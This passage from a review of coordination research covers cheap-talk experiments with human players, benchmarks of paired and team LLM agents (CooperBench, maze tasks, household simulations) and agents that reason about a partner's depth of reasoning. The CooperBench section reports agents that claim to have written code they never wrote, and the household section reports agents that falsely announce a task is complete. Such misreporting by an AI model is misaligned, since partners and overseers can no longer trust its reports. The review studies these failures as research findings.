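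*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) repeated that game and added one to which the objection does apply. In the added game, the safe action earned 700 if both players chose it and 900 if the other player chose the risky action. The 160 volunteers in Manchester played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose". Charness ran his own stag hunts in Barcelona, in which one player in each pair sent a written message.

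| Experiment | Messages | Best outcome without messages | Best outcome with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, last 11 of 22 rounds | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues, last 11 of 22 rounds | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, Cooper's payoffs | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's case | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's case | One player, before choosing | 16% | 86% |
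| Charness, Aumann's case | One player, after choosing | 13% | 38% |

Clark and colleagues' results support Aumann. Players announced the risky action about equally often in both games, but when both had announced it, both took it 93% of the time with Cooper's payoffs and only 25% of the time with Aumann's. In Aumann's game, talk also increased the share of rounds with mismatched actions from 27% to 47%.

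Charness found the opposite when the sender wrote the message before choosing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, his senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept the promise only about one time in ten, so his players weren't simply keeping their word. When the sender had to choose before writing, the case in which Farrell found Aumann's objection compelling, the results were much weaker and varied widely from group to group. Charness also ran Clark and colleagues' own payoffs with one-way messages, and 84% of pairs reached the best outcome. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, that people may trust a written note more than a computer message, or that the volunteers may have differed. He could not tell which explanation was right, so it remains unclear how much Aumann's objection matters in practice.

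Letting both players talk is not always better than letting only one talk. Cooper and colleagues found that in coordination games with an added cooperative strategy, a message from one player made the best equilibrium more common, while messages from both did not always reduce coordination failures. Two-way messages can help in a stag hunt, where both players need reassurance, but a second message can make agreement harder when players must pick one of several plans.

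In their third game, Clark and colleagues changed the payoffs so that players had every reason to be truthful. Most agreements held, but only about half of the announcements were for the risky action. Many players used the messages to secure the worse of the two equilibria, the safe one, which had a payoff of 900 instead of 1,000.

*The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007) tested larger groups. In each session, nine people played eight rounds, each choosing a number from 1 to 7 every round. In the Minimum game, each player's earnings rose with the lowest number anyone chose and fell with the player's own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If one person chose 1, anyone who had chosen 7 earned 10 cents. In the Median game, earnings depended on the group's middle choice, so one low number had little effect on the others' earnings. In some sessions,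 each person first sent a number as a message, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number.

Blume and Ortmann counted a session as successful if most of the group chose 7 at the end. In the Median game, two of eight sessions succeeded without messages and seven of eight with them. In the Minimum game, none of four succeeded without messages and six of eight with them. Average earnings in the Minimum game rose from about $4.44 to $7.60 with messages, out of a possible $10.40. There were few sessions, and the difference in the Minimum game was significant only at the 10% level.

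The Minimum game without messages shows how fragile coordination in a large group can be. About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round, but if nine people each choose 7 independently with that probability, all nine choose it only 13% of the time. In three of the four sessions, one person chose 1 and the others soon lowered their numbers.

Messages prevented such a collapse in most groups, but two of the eight failed. In those two, many people announced 7 and chose something lower, and some announced 1 and chose it. One group settled on middling numbers. The other fell to the worst outcome, and its players earned an average of $3.90, less than in any session without messages. Blume and Ortmann suggest that messages lost their meaning in these groups. Once enough people announce 7 and choose less, players can no longer use an announcement of 7 to predict what others will choose.

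### Practical obstacles to talking

In all of these experiments, the players knew the payoffs, had time set aside to talk, and chose from messages that matched the available actions. Agents outside a laboratory may lack any of these advantages. If two cars are heading towards each other, each driving at 30 metres a second, and first detect each other at 120 metres, they have two seconds before they meet. If each needs a second to compose a message, they have no time for a discussion.

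Sending a message may also use up resources. If those resources are the sender's own, each agent has a reason to wait for the other to write first, and if both wait, neither writes. If the resources belong to the team, a second message is wasteful, but sending none risks a mismatch. A rule that the lower-numbered agent writes first would solve this, but the agents must already share that convention too.

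Some agents are not allowed to tell their partner what it needs to know. A supplier's agent and a customer's agent may both want a delivery to succeed, but the supplier may forbid its agent to reveal that the factory will close for repairs that week. Private channels also cause problems when each agent needs to know that the others have the same information. If ten agents each receive the plan in a separate private message, all of them know it, but none knows that the other nine do. It is better to post the plan where all ten will see it, provided each can expect the others to look.

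A message can arrive intact and still fail because the two sides connect its words to different actions. The American and Indian drivers could both announce that they will pull over to the kerb for an ambulance. Their messages agree, so neither has a reason to ask more. But the American means the kerb on the right and the Indian means the kerb on the left, so the ambulance cannot get through. More messages of the same kind would not help, because the drivers interpret the word differently. One of them would have to name a side, and would think to do so only if they suspected that the other might mean a different kerb.

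Failures that no agent anticipates are the hardest to fix by talking. Suppose a company has one agent ordering spare parts for a machine and another redesigning the machine so that it no longer needs them. Both want to save the company money, and a single message would prevent the waste, but neither sends it because neither knows that its task affects the other's. Agents could avoid this by telling each other everything, but if 100 agents each sent their plans to every other agent, they would send 9,900 messages at each step, and one of them would still have to notice the conflict.

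## Do language-model agents coordinate when they can talk?

Programming is a good test of whether talk is enough, because two changes to a program that each work alone can fail when combined. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks of this kind, based on 12 open-source software libraries. Both agents start from the same version of a program, and each has to add or repair one feature. The two features are compatible, since the researchers wrote a version of the program that contains both and passes the tests for both. But when the researchers wrote the features separately, their own solutions conflicted in 77% of the tasks.

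Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the program, so it cannot see its partner's changes. It can message its partner in ordinary language at any time, and the partner receives the message before taking its next step. When both agents finish, software merges their changes into one program and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, one agent running on the same model attempts both features alone, which the researchers call the solo setting.

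The agents' goals are nearly identical. They are told that their changes will be merged and that they must prevent conflicts, but each is asked to complete only its own feature.

| Model | Solo successes, out of 652 | Successes by pairs, out of 652 | Pairs' successes as a share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 39% |
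| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 73% |
| All five | 1,039 (32%) | 558 (17%) | 54% |

Every model did worse in pairs than alone, but the paper is inconsistent about how much worse. Its abstract reports that success rates are 30% lower on average when agents work together, while its introduction reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed on only 25% of tasks in pairs, around 50% below their solo rate. By the counts in the table, pairs did 42% worse than solo agents for GPT-5, 45% worse for Claude, and 46% worse (15 percentage points) for all five models combined. The paper also calculates the loss with easy and hard tasks weighted equally, which gives 41%. None of these calculations gives 30%, so "a little under half" is the better summary.

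The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination when the programming is easy, but less so as it gets harder. They also tried larger groups on 46 tasks. Two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. Some decline is inevitable when more agents have to get their parts right. If each agent independently did its part 83% of the time, two would both succeed at about the observed rate, but three would all succeed only 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual decline was steeper, although the experiment was small.

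### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs of agents without the messaging tool. Removing it made no statistically significant difference to any model's success, although agents with the tool spent up to 20% of their steps on messages.

Messages did reduce conflicts between the two sets of changes. A standard merge succeeded on 20.4% of GPT-5's tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But two programmers' changes can clash over something as trivial as indentation, so the researchers also tried to repair failed merges. Software first kept both versions of the clashing lines, and if that failed too, a small model trained for the purpose resolved the conflict. After these repairs, GPT-5's pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. The average for the five models was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without. The agents had put much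 of their effort into avoiding clashes that software could fix.

Software could not fix disagreements about what the code should do. In one task, both agents had to extend a function that sorts a list into groups, for example users by city. The first agent was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups, which had to be off by default. The second was adding an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options had to go into the same few lines, so the agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words, about who would edit which lines. The second agent then reported that the first agent's option was on by default. Neither corrected the mistake, and the task failed. One sentence giving the default value and asking the partner to use it would have prevented the failure.

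The instructions may have encouraged this pattern. They required agents to specify exact file paths and line numbers and to avoid overlapping changes, but included nothing about agreeing on how the features should behave. However, the researchers had repeatedly revised the instructions in response to earlier failures, and they report that such revisions brought only marginal improvements.

Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Runs without conflicts also had about two planning messages for every question, while runs with conflicts had 1.3. These are correlations, and agents already in trouble probably ask more questions. But early plans were associated with fewer conflicts in seven of eight bands of task difficulty, which makes it less likely that this link merely reflects easier tasks. An early plan is the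 closest thing in these runs to the leader's announcement that the optimistic argument relies on.

To find out why coordination broke down, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent had clearly described its work, but the other acted as if that work were not happening. In one run, each agent announced its plan for the same file, and the first then wrote its code as though the second's would not be there.
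- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One said that it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had. The merged program had no such check.
- **Poor communication (26%).** Agents left out important information or did not answer. One asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got a reply.

These percentages correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, so another sample could easily put the causes in a different order. They also don't measure the share of all failures due to coordination, since GPT-5 failed 52% of the tasks when it worked alone.

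The broken commitments are surprising, because agents that share a goal have no motive to break a promise. These agents failed to do what they had said they would, or reported work they had not done. A partner could not discover this because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the program. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may make the problem worse, though they didn't test this. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they cannot check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but here an agent has to rely on such claims. The researchers recommend that agents paste the exact code they have agreed on into their messages, so that a partner has something definite to build on.

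Successful pairs sometimes coordinated without prompting by dividing the file into blocks of lines, confirming who would do which part, or offering the partner a choice between two complete plans. Although this was rare, it suggests that the models can coordinate well, but not reliably.

Other systems fail in similar ways, even when their designers assign roles and prescribe the order of work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such systems into poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. Misalignment, a major category, includes withholding or ignoring information that another agent needs.

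### Newer models and more structured teams

Models released in 2026 have narrowed the gap in one test but not in another. In May, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun of the full benchmark with GPT-5.5 that let two agents share their work through git, the standard tool for combining versions of a program. A smaller comparison in *Relic*, by Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), included Claude Opus 4.6. Both tests also included pairs that worked under a more structured arrangement.

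| Test | One agent | Two agents as equals | Two agents with added structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, about 650 tasks (CooperBench) | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks (Du and colleagues) | 55% | 28% | 60% |

Pairs of GPT-5.5 agents lost only about 5 points. If there were no real difference and the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. But the test does not show that the newer model coordinates better, because the agents could now also see each other's work. In the benchmark's ordinary two-agent setup, Claude Opus 4.6 still lost half of its solo successes.

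Access to each other's files created a new problem for GPT-5.5. In 32% of pairs, both agents handed in identical code, which CooperBench attributes to each copying the other until only one feature was left. In another 56%, the two versions conflicted, so the benchmark tested only the first agent's version, which supposedly lacked the second feature. These descriptions can't both be true of every such pair, because then only the 13% of pairs whose work merged cleanly could have passed, but 51% did. In many pairs, at least one agent's version must have contained both features. That agent had either brought in its partner's work or done the whole job itself, so some of these successes may owe little to a division of labour.

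The structured GPT-5.5 team had a shared task list, a shared scratchpad for notes, and a leader who combined the two agents' work. In a trial on about 50 tasks, the complete team passed 31. Without the task list it passed 20 of 48, and without the scratchpad 15 of 46. These results suggest that a written record both agents can consult helps more than being able to send messages. But the team was slower than the solo agent, taking a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds. The second agent typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the leader then worked for about as long again.

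Small differences between teams are weak evidence. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared coordination systems on tasks where the agents had something to read from each other, and found no detectable effect at its sample size. Du and colleagues' structured pairs succeeded 28 times and a solo agent 26 times, a difference that is also too small to mean much. The structured pairs' lead over the unstructured pairs, which succeeded 13 times, is much more convincing.

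Relic, a system by Du and colleagues, targets broken commitments. When agents repeatedly run into the same problem, such as one changing a shared part of a program without telling the others, they can propose a rule against it. If the group adopts the rule, software enforces it, for example by blocking a change until another agent has reviewed it. In a separate test, new agents with no rules from earlier teams wrote programs that behaved correctly 25.4% of the time. The rate was 34.6% for agents that received the rules as text and 41.2% for agents whose software also enforced them. Knowing the rules explained more of the improvement than enforcement did, but agents did not follow them reliably enough from text alone.

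In a larger experiment with ten software projects and three models, the same researchers found that teams could outperform a single agent. They measured the share of groups of related requirements that the finished program met in full. A single agent met 8.2%. An ordinary eight-agent team met 16.0% but processed about 13 times as much text. A team with enforced rules met 19.8% and processed about twice as much text as the single agent. These projects were much bigger than CooperBench's features, which change an average of about 52 lines each, so there was more work to divide.

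In all these experiments, the agents are told about each other. Agents that only have the means to communicate may not use it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studied agents with a shared store of notes and no instruction to coordinate. In the study it set out to replicate, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none of 50. The replication found broadly the same pattern, and in its main experiment, agents never succeeded together without coordinating. The differences came mainly from whether agents wrote anything in the store, rather than whether they read it. Agents that wrote nothing failed to notice that a partner needed to know something, and a better channel would not fix that.

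### Solving a maze with half a map each

A programming task mixes coordination with a lot of technical work. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler task, in which two agents find a route through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each agent's map hides about half of the squares, but the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on each move before they make it. They can talk however they like for up to 50 turns, and then another model extracts the agreed route from the conversation.

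A pair's score is the proportion of the route it completed. If the shortest route has a steps and the agents' last valid position is b steps from the goal, the score is (a − b)/a. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Thirty-two models attempted the maze in three setups: one agent with the complete map, one agent with both half-maps, and two copies of the same model with one half-map each. The second setup separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. With the complete map, about half of the models were nearly perfect. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the half-maps alone, and almost all did significantly worse with a partner than alone. This drop was especially large for distilled models, which are smaller models trained to reproduce the behaviour of larger ones.

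Limited communication capacity cannot explain this result. A map has only 36 squares, so each agent could send its entire map in one short message, after which both would have the same information as the solo agent. But the agents often failed to establish what their messages meant. In one conversation, an agent running on Grok 3 gave positions as row, then column, while its partner, another copy of the same model, read them as column, then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted them to the problem.

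The opening message had a large effect. When OpenAI's o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In one example, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the information it lacked. GPT-4.1 mini opened by explaining only what the map symbols meant. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its looser style and planned only the next few moves.

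Davidson and colleagues used this finding to design relay inference, in which a strong model talks with a weaker one for the first few turns and is then replaced by a second copy of the weaker model. A single opening message from o3 improved the results substantially. At that point o3 had seen only half of the maze, so it couldn't simply give its partner the answer. Instead, it introduced a convention for talking about the maze, which the weaker models could follow even though they had not established one themselves. The later o3 joined the weaker models' conversation, the less it helped.

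Pairing a weak model with a strong one did not remove the gap between solo agents and pairs. These mixed pairs did worse than two copies of the strong model, even though the strong model could veto any bad move. Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design, because solo agents had an explicit chance to review and correct their route.

### Why more information can make a team worse

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, used similar mazes to test what agents should tell each other. In one test of two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, each agent received everything its partner had written, including its reasoning where available. The agents' success rate was close to zero, even though GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the complete map.

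The contrast is less stark than it looks. The solo agent had a complete map, so it didn't have to combine two half-maps. Shi and colleagues also gave no partial credit, so an agent that chose correctly 70% of the time at each of eight steps would solve only about 6% of the mazes. And nobody ran this test on a leading model. Still, these agents clearly didn't benefit from the information in a long message.

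Short messages can lose information too. Shi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical example, in which Alice and Bob have to decide between "yes" and "no". Three fair coins each show +1 or −1. Alice sees a and c, Bob sees b, and the probability that "yes" is right is

½ + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc.

Suppose that a is +1, b is −1 and c is +1. The probability is then 0.45, so the better answer is "no". Alice speaks first. She estimates 0.70, because the terms that depend on b average to zero. If she can only give her preferred answer, she says "yes". Bob now knows that a is +1, estimates 0.55 and also says "yes". He would have said "yes" whatever b was, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and keeps her wrong one. If they exchange probabilities instead, Alice can infer from Bob's 0.55 that b is −1, since he would otherwise have said 0.85. She then calculates 0.45 and chooses "no".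 Agents that exchange only answers choose the worse answer in a quarter of all cases.

The advantage depends on the probabilities being well calibrated, meaning that moves an agent gives a 70% chance of being right should be right about 70% of the time. Real models were not calibrated this well. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging preferred moves, and for GPT-4.1 mini it worked only slightly better. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct each stated probability, using the agent's raw figures and its partner's previous message. After four rounds of messages, every model's average success rate was at least twice as high as with the uncorrected probabilities.

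But much of that improvement may have had little to do with communication. The mazes always ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The correction program could learn this from its examples. When the researchers replaced it with a simple rule that overrode any preference for up or left, GPT-5.4 nano did about as well. The full correction did better than the rule only for GPT-5, and only slightly. Success also remained far below that of a small model trained directly on such mazes.

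### When talking does help

*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of CooperBench on household chores. It placed teams of agents in a simulated apartment, where they saw their surroundings in images and had to find objects and put them in the right places. Each of the 96 tasks had two versions. In the parallel version, every agent could enter every room. In the sequential version, each agent could enter only certain rooms, so they had to hand objects to one another. At every step, the agents exchanged messages before acting.

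When the researchers removed the messages, teams did worse across the models they tested. The loss was much greater in the sequential tasks and grew with the size of the team. This fits the theory well, because an agent that has to hand over a cup needs to know where its partner is waiting. In the parallel tasks, most models also did better with two agents than with one, even though each of the two had only half as many steps. In one set of runs, Qwen3-32B completed 56 tasks alone and 72 with a second agent, while GPT-5 mini went from 87 to 88.

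Several differences could explain why messages mattered here and not in CooperBench, though no experiment has separated them. Sending a message in the apartment did not use up a step. Agents saw the results of their actions after every step, so they could discover a misunderstanding quickly, while the programming agents discovered theirs only after the merge. No software fixed the problems that agents caused by getting in each other's way. Useful instructions could also be very short. Runs in which one agent asked another to take a specific action, such as picking up a certain object, were 12 to 13 percentage points more successful than other runs. Dividing the work more loosely by room or by task was associated with little benefit in parallel tasks and with worse results in sequential ones.

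Even here, talking did not prevent every coordination failure. Performance generally rose as the researchers added agents, then levelled off and fell. In teams of five, agents running on Qwen3-32B tried to pick up the same object in 57.4% of cases. InternVL3.5, which did well alone, did worse with a partner, and its largest version had the most duplicate attempts of any model in teams of two. In 1% to 1.5% of cases, one agent wrongly announced that the task was complete and the others stopped work. When this happened, success dropped by 73.7% in parallel tasks and 40.9% in sequential ones. The optimistic argument requires agents to trust each other's announcements, but agents that do so also pass on each other's mistakes.

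The best form of communication also varied by task and model. When agents shared a memory instead of sending messages, they did better on parallel tasks and used far less text, but did worse on sequential tasks, where timing mattered. A leader who assigned the work helped most models in teams of two, but GPT-5.4 did about as well when every agent told the others its plans.

### What a solo agent can and cannot tell us

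The coordination gap is useful for deciding whether to give a task to a team or to a single agent. Someone using GPT-5 on a CooperBench task should give both features to one agent. The comparison is also demanding for the team, because the solo agent already has everything that team members would have to communicate.

When a pair does worse than a solo agent, the gap shows that dividing the work hurt performance, but not why. In CooperBench, each paired agent has to learn about its partner's feature, agree on a design, keep track of changes it can't see, and merge the work successfully. The solo agent has none of these problems. Some of them depend on the agents' skill, and others on the tools and rules that the researchers gave them. Davidson and colleagues' middle test is a better control because it gives one agent both half-maps, which removes the partner but keeps the information in the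 same form.

The size of the gap also depends on the solo score. Khatua and colleagues point out that a drop in success from 50% to 30% and a drop from 80% to 60% are both 20 points, but the first is a loss of 40% of the successes and the second only 25%. They prefer to measure the share of solo successes that a model keeps when it has to coordinate. That measure can make a weak model look good. Qwen3-30B kept 73%, the highest share of the five models, but it had only 41 solo successes, and the ones it kept may have been on tasks so easy that coordination hardly mattered.

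Du and colleagues excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks as broken. If no agent can pass those tasks, the original success rates for solo agents and pairs are both too low. Excluding the tasks would raise both rates by the same proportion, so the gap in percentage points would widen but the ratio between the rates would stay the same.

Many jobs can't be given to a single agent. The material may be too long for one model to read at once, its owners may not want to put it all in one place, or the job may need robots in different rooms. In Liu and colleagues' sequential tasks, a solo agent would be unable to reach some of the objects, so the useful comparison is between a team that can talk and the same team without messages. Time can matter too. GPT-5.5's unstructured pairs took a median of 3 minutes 26 seconds per CooperBench task, 24 seconds less than the solo agent, and an owner in a hurry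 might accept a slightly lower success rate to save that time. However, the solo agent's time was somewhat inflated because it ran on a busier machine.

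## Does reasoning about a partner's reasoning help?

In the failed CooperBench runs that researchers read by hand, the most common cause was that one agent acted as if its partner's announced work were not happening. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list this kind of breakdown among six ways an organisation's own agents can fail together. They call it deficient theory of mind, meaning that an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, wants or will do. The obvious remedy is to make agents better at modelling their partners, and it may be the only one when agents cannot exchange messages. But an agent's partner may be modelling it too, so each agent has to decide how many levels deep to reason.

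### How depth of reasoning works

An agent's theory-of-mind order is the depth of its reasoning about its partner's reasoning. An agent of order 0 ignores its partner's reasoning and treats the partner as part of its surroundings. An agent of order 1 works out what an order-0 partner would do and chooses the best reply. An agent of order 2 does the same for an order-1 partner, so it has to work out what that partner expects it to do. In general, an agent of order k predicts that its partner will act like an agent of order k − 1 and chooses the best reply.

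In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side to illustrate the trouble that reasoning about a partner's reasoning can cause. Suppose the road has a rock wall on one side and a drop on the other, and the cars can pass only if they take opposite sides. A driver who doesn't consider the other's reasoning stays near the wall.

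| Driver's order | Expects the other driver to take | Takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No prediction | Wall side |
| 1 | Wall side | Drop side |
| 2 | Drop side | Wall side |
| 3 | Wall side | Drop side |

Two drivers of order 1 each expect the other to stay near the wall, so both swerve towards the drop and collide. Two drivers of order 2 collide near the wall. In both cases, each driver assumes the other reasons one step less, which is false whenever both reason to the same depth. The American and Indian drivers who each adopted the other's habit failed for the same reason, since both reasoned at order 1.

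Two drivers pass each other safely if their orders differ by one. Mu and colleagues call such orders aligned. The deeper reasoner correctly predicts which side the other will take and takes the opposite one. This works even if the shallower reasoner has the wrong idea of its partner. On a road with only two sides, a difference of three would work as well, because every even order takes the wall side and every odd order takes the drop side.

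### Language models at fixed depths

Mu and colleagues built agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 on Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B and ran every pairing 30 times in each of five settings. The agents couldn't send messages. To predict its partner's choice, an agent's software first asked the model to choose as a hypothetical partner one order lower would, so the model never had to work out several layers of belief in one step.

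Two settings were versions of a repeated matrix game. In each of 15 rounds, both agents chose A or B at the same time, and each earned 5 points if their choices differed and nothing if they matched, for a maximum of 75. Each agent saw its partner's last choice in one version and how often its partner had chosen each option in the other. Two other settings were grids on which each agent had to reach its own target within 30 steps, without entering its partner's square or swapping places with it. The second grid was so narrow that one agent had to move away from its target to let the other pass. The last setting was Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen. They had 100 steps to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it.

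The table shows rounded averages, with both seatings of each pair combined. Mu and colleagues counted a failed run as using the maximum number of steps.

| Orders of the two agents | Matrix game, last choice (points) | Matrix game, counts (points) | First grid (steps) | Narrow grid (steps) | Kitchen (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
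| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

The scores of exactly 0 and 75 follow from the rules. Every matrix game began with both agents on the same option, say A. An order-0 agent sees its partner on A and switches to B. An order-1 agent expects that switch and stays on A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. If both agents switch or both stay, they clash again, and the same reasoning makes them clash in every later round. If one switches and the other stays, they earn 5 points each and have no reason to move again.

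When the agents saw counts instead, clashing pairs often switched between A and B at the same time until both options had appeared about equally often. Random variation in the model's output then occasionally let a pair stop clashing. Two order-1 agents never stopped clashing, because neither ever switched.

In the kitchen, the same clash occurred when two cooks got in each other's way. In one run, both agents approached the pot at the fifth step, and an order-0 partner tried to enter the square that the other agent wanted. In a second run, an order-1 partner expected the other agent to go there and waited. An agent that knew which kind of partner it had could have yielded to the order-0 partner and moved ahead of the order-1 partner.

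### An agent that works out its partner's depth

Mu and colleagues therefore designed an agent that estimates its partner's order as they play. At each step, it predicts what partners of orders 0, 1 and 2 would each do, selects one of these predictions, and chooses the action that fits it. It then sees what its partner actually did and records which predictions were wrong.

The problem resembles choosing among forecasters without knowing which is reliable, and there are standard rules for that. Mu and colleagues tried two:

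- **Follow-the-Leader** always trusts the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes so far.
- **Hedge** gives each hypothesis a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by about 0.37 after every mistake. It then picks a hypothesis at random, with a chance proportional to its weight, so a hypothesis with a poor record still guides some choices.

Both rules worked well with partners of fixed order. In the matrix game, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners of orders 0 and 2, and 70 with partners of order 1. Judging by these scores, it started out assuming order 0. It would then expect an order-1 partner to switch, and so would stay. The partner would stay too, and that one clash would be enough to identify the partner's order. Hedge averaged between 70 and about 73 with the same partners, slightly less overall, because it sometimes acted on a hypothesis despite evidence against it.

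Pairs of adaptive agents using Follow-the-Leader scored 0 in every matrix game. If both start by assuming order 0, both stay. Each then concludes that the other is of order 1, so both switch. That counts as a mistake for the order-1 hypothesis, so all three hypotheses now have one mistake each and the cycle starts again. Two Hedge agents avoided this cycle because their random picks soon differed. They averaged about 68 when they saw each other's last choice and 64 when they saw counts. On the narrow grid, two Hedge agents took an average of 9 steps and two Follow-the-Leader agents took 27. In the kitchen, both kinds of pair took about 51 steps.

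Randomness alone would explain most of Hedge's success in the matrix game. Suppose an agent ignores its partner's reasoning, tosses a coin after every clash to decide whether to switch, and keeps its choice once the two agents' choices differ. It would clash once on average and score about 70, whether its partner had a fixed order or was a copy of itself. Modelling the partner can therefore add at most 5 points in this game. The grids and the kitchen are a better test because agents there have more than two options, but Mu and colleagues did not compare their agents with one that merely randomises after a clash.

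Mu and colleagues compared the adaptive agents with other kinds of agent in the kitchen, where every agent played with a range of partners. Agents of fixed order averaged between 56 and 65 steps. The adaptive agents averaged 48 with Follow-the-Leader and 49 with Hedge. An agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a language model, also averaged 49. The adaptive agents mostly classified this agent as order 0, so Mu and colleagues infer that it does not really reason about its partners, although it coordinated about as well as the agents that do.

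### When equal depth does no harm

These failures depended on how the experiments were set up. One message, such as "I'll take A", would have ended the clash in the matrix game. If the agents had started at random, about half of the pairs would have chosen different options in the first round and probably kept to them. The tasks also rewarded agents for doing different things. If the matrix game had paid them for choosing the same option, two agents that both started on A would have succeeded at every order. The order-0 agent would choose A again, the order-1 agent would expect A and choose it, and the same would hold at higher orders. In a matching game, depth matters only if the agents start with different habits.

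Even where agents need to differ, the effect weakened when they had more ways to do so. Mu and colleagues repeated the matrix game with three options, two of which would fit any choice the partner made. Random play would average 50 points. When agents saw their partner's last choice, aligned pairs averaged about 64 points and other pairs about 57. With one seating, the pair of orders 1 and 2 averaged 46.5, worse than random play. But the researchers also raised the setting that controls how random the model's outputs are, from 0.1 to 0.9, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the third option.

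An independent test of the adaptive agent found a much smaller benefit. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, ran it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in three standard Overcooked kitchens. It scored 98.9 on average, compared with 94.7 for the same model alone. It gained 11 points in one kitchen, but the differences in the other two (a gain of about 3 and a loss of about 1) could easily be due to chance. The kitchen in Mu and colleagues' experiment was perfectly symmetrical, so neither cook was the obvious one to use any piece of equipment. In an ordinary kitchen, the layout may suggest who should do what, which leaves fewer clashes for the agents to resolve by reasoning.

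### Where deeper reasoning pays

The computer scientists Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij have used simulations of simple programs to study the value of each order of reasoning about others. Their agents make no reasoning errors and can fall back on a lower order when its predictions are better. The simulations therefore measure how much depth helps an agent that has mastered it, but don't show whether a language model can master it.

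Reasoning more deeply about the other player helps most reliably in competition. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had agents play rock-paper-scissors and three other games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, an order-0 player expects its opponent to repeat its last move. If I played scissors last time, an order-0 opponent will play rock, so as an order-1 player I play paper. An order-2 player considers that its opponent may be reasoning this way and chooses the move that beats the result. In matches of 20 rounds, order 1 usually beat order 0, and order 2 beat order 1 by almost as much. Order 3 had only a small advantage over order 2. Order 4 had none over order 3, and the faster learner tended to win those matches.

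The small number of moves in rock-paper-scissors does not fully explain this limit. In a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other, order 3 still had only a small advantage over order 2. In another five-move version, each move loses to two others, and reasoning about the opponent became less valuable at every depth. A player who correctly predicts the opponent's move in that version has two equally good replies, which makes the player harder to predict. The third option in Mu and colleagues' game may have weakened the effect of depth in the same way.

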